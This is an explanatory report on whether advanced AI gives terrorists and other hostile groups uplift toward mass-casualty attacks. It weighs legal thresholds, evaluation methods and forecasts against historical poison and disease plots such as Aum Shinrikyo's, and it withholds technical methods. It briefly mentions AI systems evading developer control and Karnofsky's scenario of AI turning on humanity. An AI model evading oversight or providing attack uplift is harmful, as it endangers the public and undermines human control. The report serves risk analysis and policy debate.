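# How advanced AI could help hostile groups cause mass harm: the evidence on weapons, sabotage and coercion

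## What counts as catastrophic misuse, and how it can be studied

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of a highly capable AI system by people who want to cause death, injury or destruction on a large scale. Concern centres on the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, because a model that helps a student with chemistry or a company with its software might also help someone prepare an attack. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies on these dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies and describes how they all rely on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks, that call for stronger protections.

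Here, a hostile group means people acting together to cause serious harm, such as a terrorist organisation, a cult, a criminal gang or a state-backed unit. These groups differ enormously in what they can already do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Company policies are rarely this specific. Zhang found that Magic, a small AI developer, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

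The attacker's starting point matters because the aim is to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI than with the other resources they already have. If a team would complete a task 10% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 15% of the time with a model added, the uplift is five percentage points. The result therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, measures help to people with basic technical training against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots existed. That comparison captures what AI as a whole has added. Someone deciding whether to release one more model may instead want to compare it with the models already in circulation, and that uplift could be close to zero even if the total since 2021 is large. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, in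 a version that the company has since replaced, came closer to this second approach, since its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

In misuse, a person has the harmful aim, even if software does most of the work. Developers usually call the separate danger of an AI escaping human direction "loss of control". The distinction is less clear when a gang gives an AI agent a criminal goal and then leaves it unattended, but this report counts that as misuse because the aim is still the gang's.

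The harms fall into a few broad kinds. Biological weapons spread disease, and some agents can pass from person to person, so the harm may spread far beyond the place of attack. Chemical weapons poison people directly. Attackers could also poison water or food, reaching people through systems they use every day. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so the attacker can demand payment. Sabotage aims to stop or damage a system whose failure endangers the public, such as a power grid or a hospital network. Coercion uses hostages, threats or extortion to force a decision from a government, company or official.

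### The numbers behind "catastrophic"

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

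California's threshold of fifty people was a political choice. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as more than 100 people. New York also lowered its number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the state's original threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, but the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition. The Illinois law of 2026 repeats it almost word for word, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The $1 billion figure stayed the same throughout.

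Companies' definitions have been less consistent. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), issued in August of that year by the developer of the Grok models, set the minimum at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adopted California's definition instead, and the newest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains no figure for deaths or dollars. OpenAI uses two definitions at once. Its governance framework follows California's fairly closely, but its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this minimum high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting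 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy after one of its models came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the figure may change.

| Source | People | Money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damages | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure |
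| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident of one of the three listed types |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| OpenAI, preparedness policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Severe harm in general |
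| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Four named areas of risk |

Small differences in wording can decide whether an event counts as catastrophic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer than 50 people when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995, but it injured many more. A similar attack would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths but might well meet one that also counts serious injuries.

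The larger gap concerns attacks that people direct. If a gang used an AI tool to spread ransomware through a hospital network and sixty patients died, SB 53 as worded seems not to cover it, because people supervised the attack and nobody used one of the listed kinds of weapon. A kidnapping that an AI helped to plan would be excluded for the same reason, and a poisoned reservoir would count only if the poison qualified as a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's own categories are broader and include help that a model gives to malicious people in large cyberattacks. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a hundred separate attacks costing $50 million each would not count, despite totaling $5 billion, because each is far below the threshold.

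Thresholds based on deaths and property damage miss some harms entirely. A group might frighten a city's residents into leaving, or win the release of prisoners with a threat it never has to carry out, without killing anyone or destroying any property. A stock market crash after an attack would not count towards the billion-dollar threshold either, since California and New York both exclude lost share value. These limits are defensible because regulators need quantities that a court can establish, and deaths and repair bills are much easier to count than panic or a political concession. The thresholds are also meant only to settle what developers must assess and report. They work tolerably well as a floor for physical destruction but badly as a guide to coercion.

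A risk tolerance, the greatest risk that an organisation will accept, must specify a probability as well as a severity. A developer can adopt California's figure of 50 casualties without stating whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of reaching it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve company policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition.

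### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts of terrorism and crime often split a threat into three parts: intent is the wish to cause the harm, capability is the knowledge, skill, money and organisation to do it, and opportunity is access to the materials, place or system the plan requires. A group needs all three at the same time, so they combine by multiplication. In an invented example, twenty groups want to carry out a certain kind of attack in a given year. One in fifty has the capability, and one in ten of those finds an opportunity. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. If AI triples the share of capable groups and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. If no capable group can find an opportunity, the rate stays at zero even when capability triples.

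AI could matter most directly by increasing an attacker's capability, and knowledge is the part of capability that a model can supply most easily. Knowledge alone is not enough to build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI notes that a builder would need classified expertise and would also face large physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which a chatbot can't remove. In attacks on computer networks, AI may increase both capability and opportunity, because finding a way into a system is itself a task for software. Company assessments of this risk have changed quickly. In December 2025, xAI reported that outside testers had placed its models below a human professional at offensive cyber tasks. By June 2026, xAI wrote that frontier models set up as agents could already give attackers meaningful uplift.

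AI seems to affect intent less than the other factors, but intent can still change. A group that had dismissed an idea as far beyond its abilities might take it up again if an assistant made it look feasible. The factors multiplied above would then not be independent, because a change in perceived capability would change how many groups want to try. This could also make people safer, since a group that overestimates what AI can do for it may waste years on a plan that fails.

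Tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, is an especially hard part of capability to pass on because written instructions don't fully convey it. A cook who has made a sauce a hundred times knows things that the recipe leaves out. One of the main disputes in the field is how far AI can substitute for this knowledge. Test makers have tried to measure it with questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and Zhang reports that on one such test the best models of 2025 scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts. However, a written test measures only the part of the skill that someone has put into words.

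Developers cannot simply remove dangerous knowledge from their models, because most of it is dual use, meaning it can both help and harm. The biology that helps to design a vaccine overlaps with the biology of disease, and people who repair software flaws must first know how to find them. Safeguards, the measures developers use to try to prevent harmful use of their models, therefore have to account for the purpose of a request as well as its subject. For example, xAI reserved the right to answer some otherwise restricted questions for vetted users such as safety auditors.

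### Evidence about events that are rare or have never happened

Aviation became safe largely by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which leaves little room for that kind of learning. Researchers must estimate the chance of events that have happened only a few times or never, and each method of estimating it misses something different.

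The historical record is the only evidence about real groups with real motives, and it shows where their plans broke down. But it contains few cases, nearly all of them from before capable AI. A few years without an attack are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that no AI-assisted attack of some particular kind occurs in four years, roughly the time that capable chatbots have been public. If the chance of such an attack were 50% a year, four years would still pass without one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625), so the usual 5% standard of statistics would not rule out even that rate. After fifty years without an attack, the highest yearly chance that could not be ruled out would be about 6%, but only if conditions had stayed the same, and with AI they have not.

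Researchers can test the models themselves before a disaster happens. Automated tests put thousands of questions or tasks to a model cheaply and repeatably, but they capture little of the trial and error of a real project. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. The results depend heavily on which specialists take part and what resources they have. Uplift trials compare people who have AI access with people who do not. They come closest to measuring how much AI would help an attacker, but their results also depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks. Cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of computer networks built for testing, let an AI attempt an attack without hurting anyone, but success there does not guarantee success against a live system that staff are monitoring.

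Researchers and developers disagree about how much a reassuring test result is worth. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, as Zhang reports, that existing tests can reveal danger but can never establish safety. OpenAI holds that some evaluations help to rule out a dangerous level of ability. That is reasonable when a model fails at something easy that any attacker would need to do. But such failures disappear as models improve, and OpenAI itself treats each measurement as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later draw more out of the same model. Also in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model could help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. Krueger's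 view looks stronger with each generation of models. His claim that tests can reveal danger still needs a qualification, because a high score shows that a model has a dangerous ability but not whether any group would manage to use it in an attack.

Unlike tests, reports of misuse in deployed systems involve people with actual hostile aims, but they cover only those who were caught. They also include little about open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, because developers cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines. Experts can combine all of this evidence into a probability, but for an event that has never occurred, they have no record of successful forecasts to check.

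### Why responsible accounts leave out methods

A responsible account of misuse gives the people, dates, numbers and results but leaves out the technique, even when it is already public. A hostile group needs time and judgement to find, check and fit together pieces scattered across many sources, and a writer who gathers them does that work for the group. xAI lists this kind of compiling as one way an AI without safeguards could speed up weapons development. Leaving out details also makes a claim harder for outsiders to verify, as Zhang observes of safety tests. As a compromise, California's law lets developers black out passages for public safety, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as safety permits, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

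## Why AI might plan an attack faster than people can, and why that might matter little

Large projects often stall before the physical work starts, because people have to find expertise they lack and redraft plans that won't work. Capable AI might shorten this stage for a hostile group, as it does for a company or a university. The argument for this rests on four premises, about expertise, numbers, revision and secrecy. All four could be true without attacks becoming much more likely.

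Building a bridge takes expertise from engineers, lawyers, accountants and people who know the river. One AI model can answer questions in all of those fields in a single conversation, so a small team doesn't have to find, persuade and pay a specialist in each. The model may also identify conflicts between fields that separate advisers easily miss, such as a design choice that creates a legal problem.

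Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has trained a model can run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older essay about AI systems turning on humanity by themselves. He supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce 5–10% the size of the world's working-age population. He argued that so many systems could be dangerous even if they were no cleverer than people. His estimate applies only partly to misuse, because a gang wouldn't own a developer's computers and could use only as many copies as it had the money or hardware to run.

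AI can also speed up revision. A human reviewer might take a week to return a draft, while one copy of a model can criticise it and another can rewrite it within minutes, as many times as the user likes. This works for faults that someone could find by reading, such as a budget that doesn't add up, but people would still have to run the equipment to discover that a particular pump leaks.

A group that needs fewer recruits has fewer people who might talk, make a mistake or turn out to be informers. Suppose that each member has a 5% chance of exposing the plan before it is complete, independently of the others. A group of twelve then has about a 46% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.95¹²), and a group of four has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴). These figures are invented, and they assume that the AI replaces eight people without adding any risk of its own. That is doubtful if a company hosts the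 model, because the company can monitor how customers use it. The smaller group also has eight fewer people to do physical work.

### Separating ability from restraint

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, moves from how fast people could attack to who could attack at all. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the physical world may slow it down.

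Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the motive to cause mass destruction. Someone able to cause a plague has probably trained for years and has a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline and skill. Amodei fears that AI would change this by giving an expert's ability to loners who lack the expert's reasons for restraint.

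An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the link between ability and motive. Suppose that among ten million adults, 1,000 have the ability to carry out a terrible act and 100 have the motive. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 1,000 × 100 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.01. It would be lower if able people were less likely than others to have the motive. But if AI gave the ability to everyone with the motive, the number would be 100, at least ten thousand times as many. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that the AI supplies every missing skill and that all 100 people follow through.

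Amodei says the best objection is that people who could use AI to carry out such an attack wouldn't do it. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and a project lasting months may demand more patience than they have, even with an AI guiding each step. A weapon that might also harm its user, or that can't single out a chosen victim, may not appeal to them either. He still considers this weak protection, because ideologically committed terrorists do sometimes prepare for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did, and one attacker with a rare motive is enough. He thinks attacks are unlikely to occur as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk once the chances add up across millions of people and several years.

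His most concrete evidence concerns the likelihood of success rather than speed. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling that likelihood in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This is a company's estimate about its own products, and a very small chance would still be small after tripling. But a change in the likelihood of success bears more directly on the danger than the number of hours saved.

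In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), Brian Fishman makes a version of the argument that requires much less capable technology. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he discloses. He expects ever-smaller groups to use AI for targeted violence with fairly simple autonomous weapons, and he thinks such attacks will probably happen within a few years. He bases this on what AI has done in software, where it has made strong programmers extraordinary and also let people who couldn't program build things. He considers the second change just as revolutionary as the first.

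Terrorists have often accepted cruder weapons than the precise, dependable ones armies want, so Fishman thinks free open-weight models may be good enough for them. Slow adoption doesn't reassure him, because in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting the new social media, and three years later it was adopting them in earnest. Most of the attacks he describes would fall below the legal thresholds for catastrophe. They also wouldn't require the "powerful AI" that Amodei's argument depends on, so Fishman's forecast is easier to believe.

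### How the premises hold up in legitimate work

Companies and universities have measured what AI does for their own staff, and the results support some of the premises better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examined how agents speed up the company's AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

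A plan is a chain of such tasks, so it can fail at any step. If a project needed five in a row and each succeeded independently 46% of the time, all five would succeed unaided only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). A person who retries failed tasks can do much better, but only if they recognise the failures. If the success rate per task rose to 90%, the same chain would succeed unaided 59% of the time. The share of shorter tasks completed doubled in seven months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

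Running many copies of an AI at once already works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure, 3.1 days, measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace, because people still decide what needs doing. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Few hostile groups could pay that for long, although a group backed by a state might.

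The premise about expertise has less support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI made most of the decisions about how to do it. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, which fits Fishman's point about non-programmers, but the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

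Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for greater expertise. A novice would presumably need such help at least as often, and would be worse at knowing when to ask for it.

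AI speeds up research as a whole by far less than tenfold. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, that means working about 1.2 times as fast (40 ÷ 33). They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because ideas and computations now arrive faster than physical experiments can check them. Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

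These comparisons could understate the help a hostile group would get. Scientists can ask their colleagues, but a group working in secret may have nobody it can safely ask, so a competent adviser would help it more. An attacker may also only want to repeat what others have done, whereas scientists must find something new. The comparisons could also overstate the help, because OpenAI's researchers are experts with enormous budgets, and software can often check their work automatically. Overall, the figures make fast drafting and parallel work plausible, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a novice with AI equals a team of specialists.

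### How much time faster planning would save

Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical 24-month project with 6 months of planning and 18 months of physical work, AI that made the planning ten times faster would save 5.4 months, or 22.5%. Even instant planning would save only 25%, because the physical work would still take 18 months.

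| Invented case | Planning (months) | Physical work (months) | Total (months) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 18 | 24 | None |
| Planning twice as fast | 3 | 18 | 21 | 12.5% |
| Planning ten times as fast | 0.6 | 18 | 18.6 | 22.5% |
| Instant planning | 0 | 18 | 18 | 25% |
| Ten times as fast, and a better plan avoids 6 months of repeated work | 0.6 | 12 | 12.6 | 47.5% |
| Ten times as fast, but mistakes add 3 months of repeated work | 0.6 | 21 | 21.6 | 10% |

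Doubling the speed of planning gets half of the time that faster planning can save. After that, more speed adds little, and the quality of the plan matters much more. If poor planning was why the physical work took so long, a better plan could save more time in that work than the whole planning stage used to take. Mistakes in a plan that looks finished could cancel most of the time saved.

The saving would also be larger in a project made up mostly of planning or computer work. If planning took 18 months and physical work took 6, planning ten times faster would cut the total from 24 months to 7.8, a saving of 67.5%. The speed argument is therefore stronger for attacks on computer networks than for attacks that need a workshop or laboratory. Even a small saving can be decisive if the group faces a deadline. A group with enough money for 20 months could finish an 18.6-month project but not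 a 24-month one.

Otherwise, speed matters less than the chance of success. A group that starts again after every failure for ten years would get five attempts at 24 months each, or six at 18.6 months. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the extra one raises the chance of at least one success from about 23% to 26%. If AI instead tripled the chance per attempt to 15% without saving any time, the chance over ten years would rise to about 56%. Real groups rarely get that many tries, but the comparison shows why Amodei's claim about success, if correct, is more worrying than the claim about speed.

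### The case that AI brings efficiency and little else

Some scholars of terrorism agree that AI helps terrorists write propaganda and research targets more efficiently, but see little evidence that it lets them do things they couldn't do before. Much of the information was already easy to find online. Terrorists have also long favored tools that are cheap, easy to get, reliable and simple to adapt. AI is cheap and easy to get, but its answers can be wrong, and a group with a written plan still has to do all of the difficult practical work.

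These scholars also argue that alarm itself does harm. Money and official attention devoted to a hypothetical AI-assisted catastrophe can't go toward preventing likelier attacks, and people come to overestimate a risk they hear about constantly. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003, while terrorists were carrying out actual attacks with knives and vehicles.

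*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view. Daniel Byman of CSIS and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the brief, expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and groups have good reason to keep using what works, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and may expose their members. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which better planning can't fix. Advanced operations also depend on trust, money and experience. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent, and they note that AI will also strengthen counterterrorism.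 The brief quotes the scholars' critique, so it isn't fully independent support.

This is persuasive about the typical group but less so about the rare group that would cause a catastrophe, a difference CSIS recognises. Most terrorists have supporters whom they don't want to harm or repel, but some cults and nihilists have none and may want as many deaths as possible. CSIS concludes that small probabilities of catastrophic harm justify sustained vigilance, which is close to Amodei's position. A preference for reliable tools also protects people only while AI remains unreliable, and OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, which suggests that this could change soon. The point about costs is harder to answer. Saying that a motive "only has to materialize once" could justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, unless someone also estimates how likely it is.

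### What would change each side's mind

Neither side has published a test that it agrees in advance to accept, but their arguments imply some tests. The sceptics should reconsider if a small group without specialist training completes a difficult practical step that better-equipped groups have failed at, and investigators can trace the success to AI. They should also reconsider if the plots that police uncover become more technically ambitious, or if the time from first idea to attempted attack falls sharply across many cases. Laboratory trials could persuade them sooner by showing that novices with AI succeed at physical tasks as well as written ones.

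Amodei and Fishman should worry less if capable models without strong safeguards circulated for years and seized devices showed that hostile groups used the models mainly for propaganda and translation. They should also worry less if groups that did seek technical help kept getting stuck at the same practical steps as earlier groups. Evidence that would-be attackers give up after a few weeks, even with a patient AI to help them, would strengthen the objection Amodei already takes most seriously. A few years without a major attack shouldn't reassure him, since he predicts a delay.

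An attack by someone who had used a chatbot wouldn't settle the question either, because it wouldn't by itself show that the chatbot provided any uplift. Foiled plots are more informative because investigators can sometimes reconstruct what the group asked, what it did with the answers and where it got stuck, and then compare the plot with similar ones from before capable AI existed.

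## What happened when groups tried to use poison or disease

Few cases are on record from before capable AI. Jonathan Tucker's book *Toxic Terror* (2000) collects twelve studies of terrorists and chemical or biological weapons, covering 1946 to 1998. Only three of the groups caused mass casualties, and nearly all of the victims fell ill but survived. The table lists those three groups and the two best-known cases since.

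| Case | Aim | Killed | Ill or injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakam, Germany, 1946 | Revenge for the Holocaust | None confirmed | More than 2,000 |
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | Winning a county election | None | 751 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts, Japan, early 1990s | Apocalyptic war | None known | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent attacks, Japan, 1994 and 1995 | Stopping a court case and police raids | 20 | Thousands |
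| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Uncertain | 5 | 17 |
| Al-Qaeda's programmes, Afghanistan, until 2001 | Mass killing and deterrence | None known | None known |

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had built a commune in rural Oregon. In autumn 1984 some of them contaminated food in local restaurants with bacteria, hoping to keep other residents at home on election day so that the commune's candidates would win. The attack made 751 people ill, but the candidates won no seats. Health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers, and the truth came out only a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. If the commune had stayed united, the largest biological attack in American history might still be recorded as an ordinary outbreak. Other small attacks may be missing from the record because they were mistaken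 for ordinary outbreaks too.

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, believed that the cult would bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. Aum had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited talented scientists. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet found outside a government. Members tried several times to spread disease or toxins, including at the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion, but investigators have tied no deaths to these attempts.

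The Aum cult's nerve agent attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Thirteen of them died in Tokyo. Aum expected the end of the world, but its immediate aims in both attacks were local. In Matsumoto it wanted to stop judges from ruling against it in a land dispute, and in Tokyo it hoped to disrupt police raids that its leaders knew were coming.

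The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that reached journalists and members of Congress within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The letters carried slogans that made them look like the work of jihadists. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a terrorism research centre at West Point, the analyst Peter Bergen describes how strongly the letters affected the government. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit. The letters killed five people, too few to meet any of the legal thresholds for catastrophe, but they helped shape the president's idea of the danger facing the country.

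Al-Qaeda had a real interest in these weapons. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that American forces in Afghanistan found writings on chemical and biological warfare, laboratories where work had started, and videotapes of experiments. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the nuclear and biological efforts. Bin Laden also told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he already had material for a bomb, but Bergen considers this almost certainly an empty boast.

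Harmouch argues that the intention survives, citing a June 2025 statement in which a senior figure in al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula promised an attack greater than September 11. The statement supports the claim that al-Qaeda still wants to kill a great many people, but it doesn't commit the group to any particular weapon, so it is weak evidence that anyone is working on poison or disease.

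Two later groups used chemical weapons, with poor results. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chemical did not. Islamic State, which grew out of the same group, used chemical weapons dozens of times. It had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but Bergen judges that it never built an effective programme. This case deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about Aum, because Islamic State governed its own territory and didn't have to hide from the local police, although a military coalition was bombing it for much of that time.

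Individual supporters have also failed. Bergen lists men in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 who were preparing the same poison or had the materials to make it, but none of them used it.

### Water, crops and food

Nakam, the first group in the table, consisted of Holocaust survivors who planned in 1945 to poison the water of German cities. British authorities arrested their leader before he could bring the poison to Germany. The group then poisoned the bread at a camp for SS prisoners, which made more than 2,000 men ill. Another of Tucker's cases is The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an American white-supremacist group that kept poison to use against city water supplies. Federal agents besieged its compound in 1985 and arrested its leaders before the group had tried to use the poison.

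The water plots in this record mostly ended with arrests. Peter Gleick, who studies conflict over water, reviewed the wider history in *Water and terrorism* (2006). He concluded that attackers would find it difficult to cause mass casualties through a water system, with some possible exceptions, but that public alarm and official overreaction could do serious harm. The more recent break-ins to water companies' computers are a separate problem from the poisoning and physical destruction that his review mainly covers.

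Attacks on crops and livestock seem even rarer. In 1989 an anonymous group calling itself the Breeders claimed to be releasing crop-damaging flies in California to protest pesticide spraying. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, by Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, draws on interviews with people with long careers in biosecurity and counts this as a real attack that killed nobody. But investigators never identified the Breeders or established that they had released anything.

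In 1989, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone had poisoned fruit bound for the United States. After inspectors found traces of poison in two grapes, the United States stopped imports of Chilean fruit. Nobody fell ill, but Chile's growers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. This kind of harm depends on whether people believe the threat, so better technical advice would add little to it.

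### How Aum wasted its money and its scientists

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the fullest study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with the cult's former leaders and letters from them. The study found that Aum's senior members ran the weapons projects themselves and even drove the trucks, which kept the secret among people Asahara trusted. But they were also competing for his favour, and they often told him that their projects were going better than they were.

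Fear of discovery also set back the cult's weapons programmes. The study, as quoted by Global Security Newswire, described the Japanese police as "remarkably lax" in pursuing the cult. But occasional police action alarmed its leaders enough that they shelved the programmes several times. Danzig concluded from this that paranoia can disrupt a weapons programme even when the authorities know little about it. This suggests that ordinary enforcement against a group's other crimes may slow a weapons project that no one has detected.

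Secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn from each other. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley compared large state programmes with smaller ones, including South Africa's and Aum's, and found that all of them were limited by how well they organised their work and shared knowledge. Covert programmes suffered more because people who must hide their work can't easily pass on what they know. When an experiment failed, a member of Aum could ask only the few others who were in on the secret, and they might be rivals.

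### The argument over what Aum proves

A National Defense University bibliography, *CBRN Annotated Bib*, notes that people who discount the danger of such attacks cite the difficulties of the Aum cult, while others cite Aum as the one terrorist group that had at least some success with chemical weapons. The argument for discounting the danger is that Aum had money, buildings, scientists and leaders willing to kill on a huge scale, and its biological programme still failed, so a poorer group will probably fail too.

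Steven Bucci, a security specialist at the Heritage Foundation, drew the opposite lesson when Danzig's study appeared. In Security Debrief's *a retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), he wrote that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics had prevented much greater harm, and that a saner group might have caused it. He has a point, but he treats Aum's madness as an accident that another group could avoid. The beliefs that made Asahara want to end the world also gave him unquestioned authority and followers who were afraid to bring him bad news. Calm competence and a desire to kill millions may therefore occur together less often than you would expect from how common each is.

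In November 2026, Marshall and Juelich disputed the claim that Aum's failure shows the risk is exaggerated, which they say security officials have repeatedly made to them. Their essay appeared in the magazine War on the Rocks and is relayed in Russian by Ovchinsky (2026), in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). In their view, Aum never had the experts that people credit it with. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and left a graduate course in virology unfinished, and most of the cult's projects fell outside that training. He gave important tasks to members with no background in biology. Such a programme draws on several sciences and on engineering, and one partly trained man couldn't cover them all.

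Second, Marshall and Juelich argue that Aum made poor use even of the knowledge it had. Secrecy cut members off from relevant expertise, decisions went by rank to leaders who didn't understand them, and rivals rushed projects forward before anyone had checked them properly. Asahara was also impatient. When he learned that one piece of equipment would take two months to arrive, he ordered his followers to improvise. Marshall and Juelich conclude from this that the failures of well-funded groups are no longer evidence that such groups will fail again.

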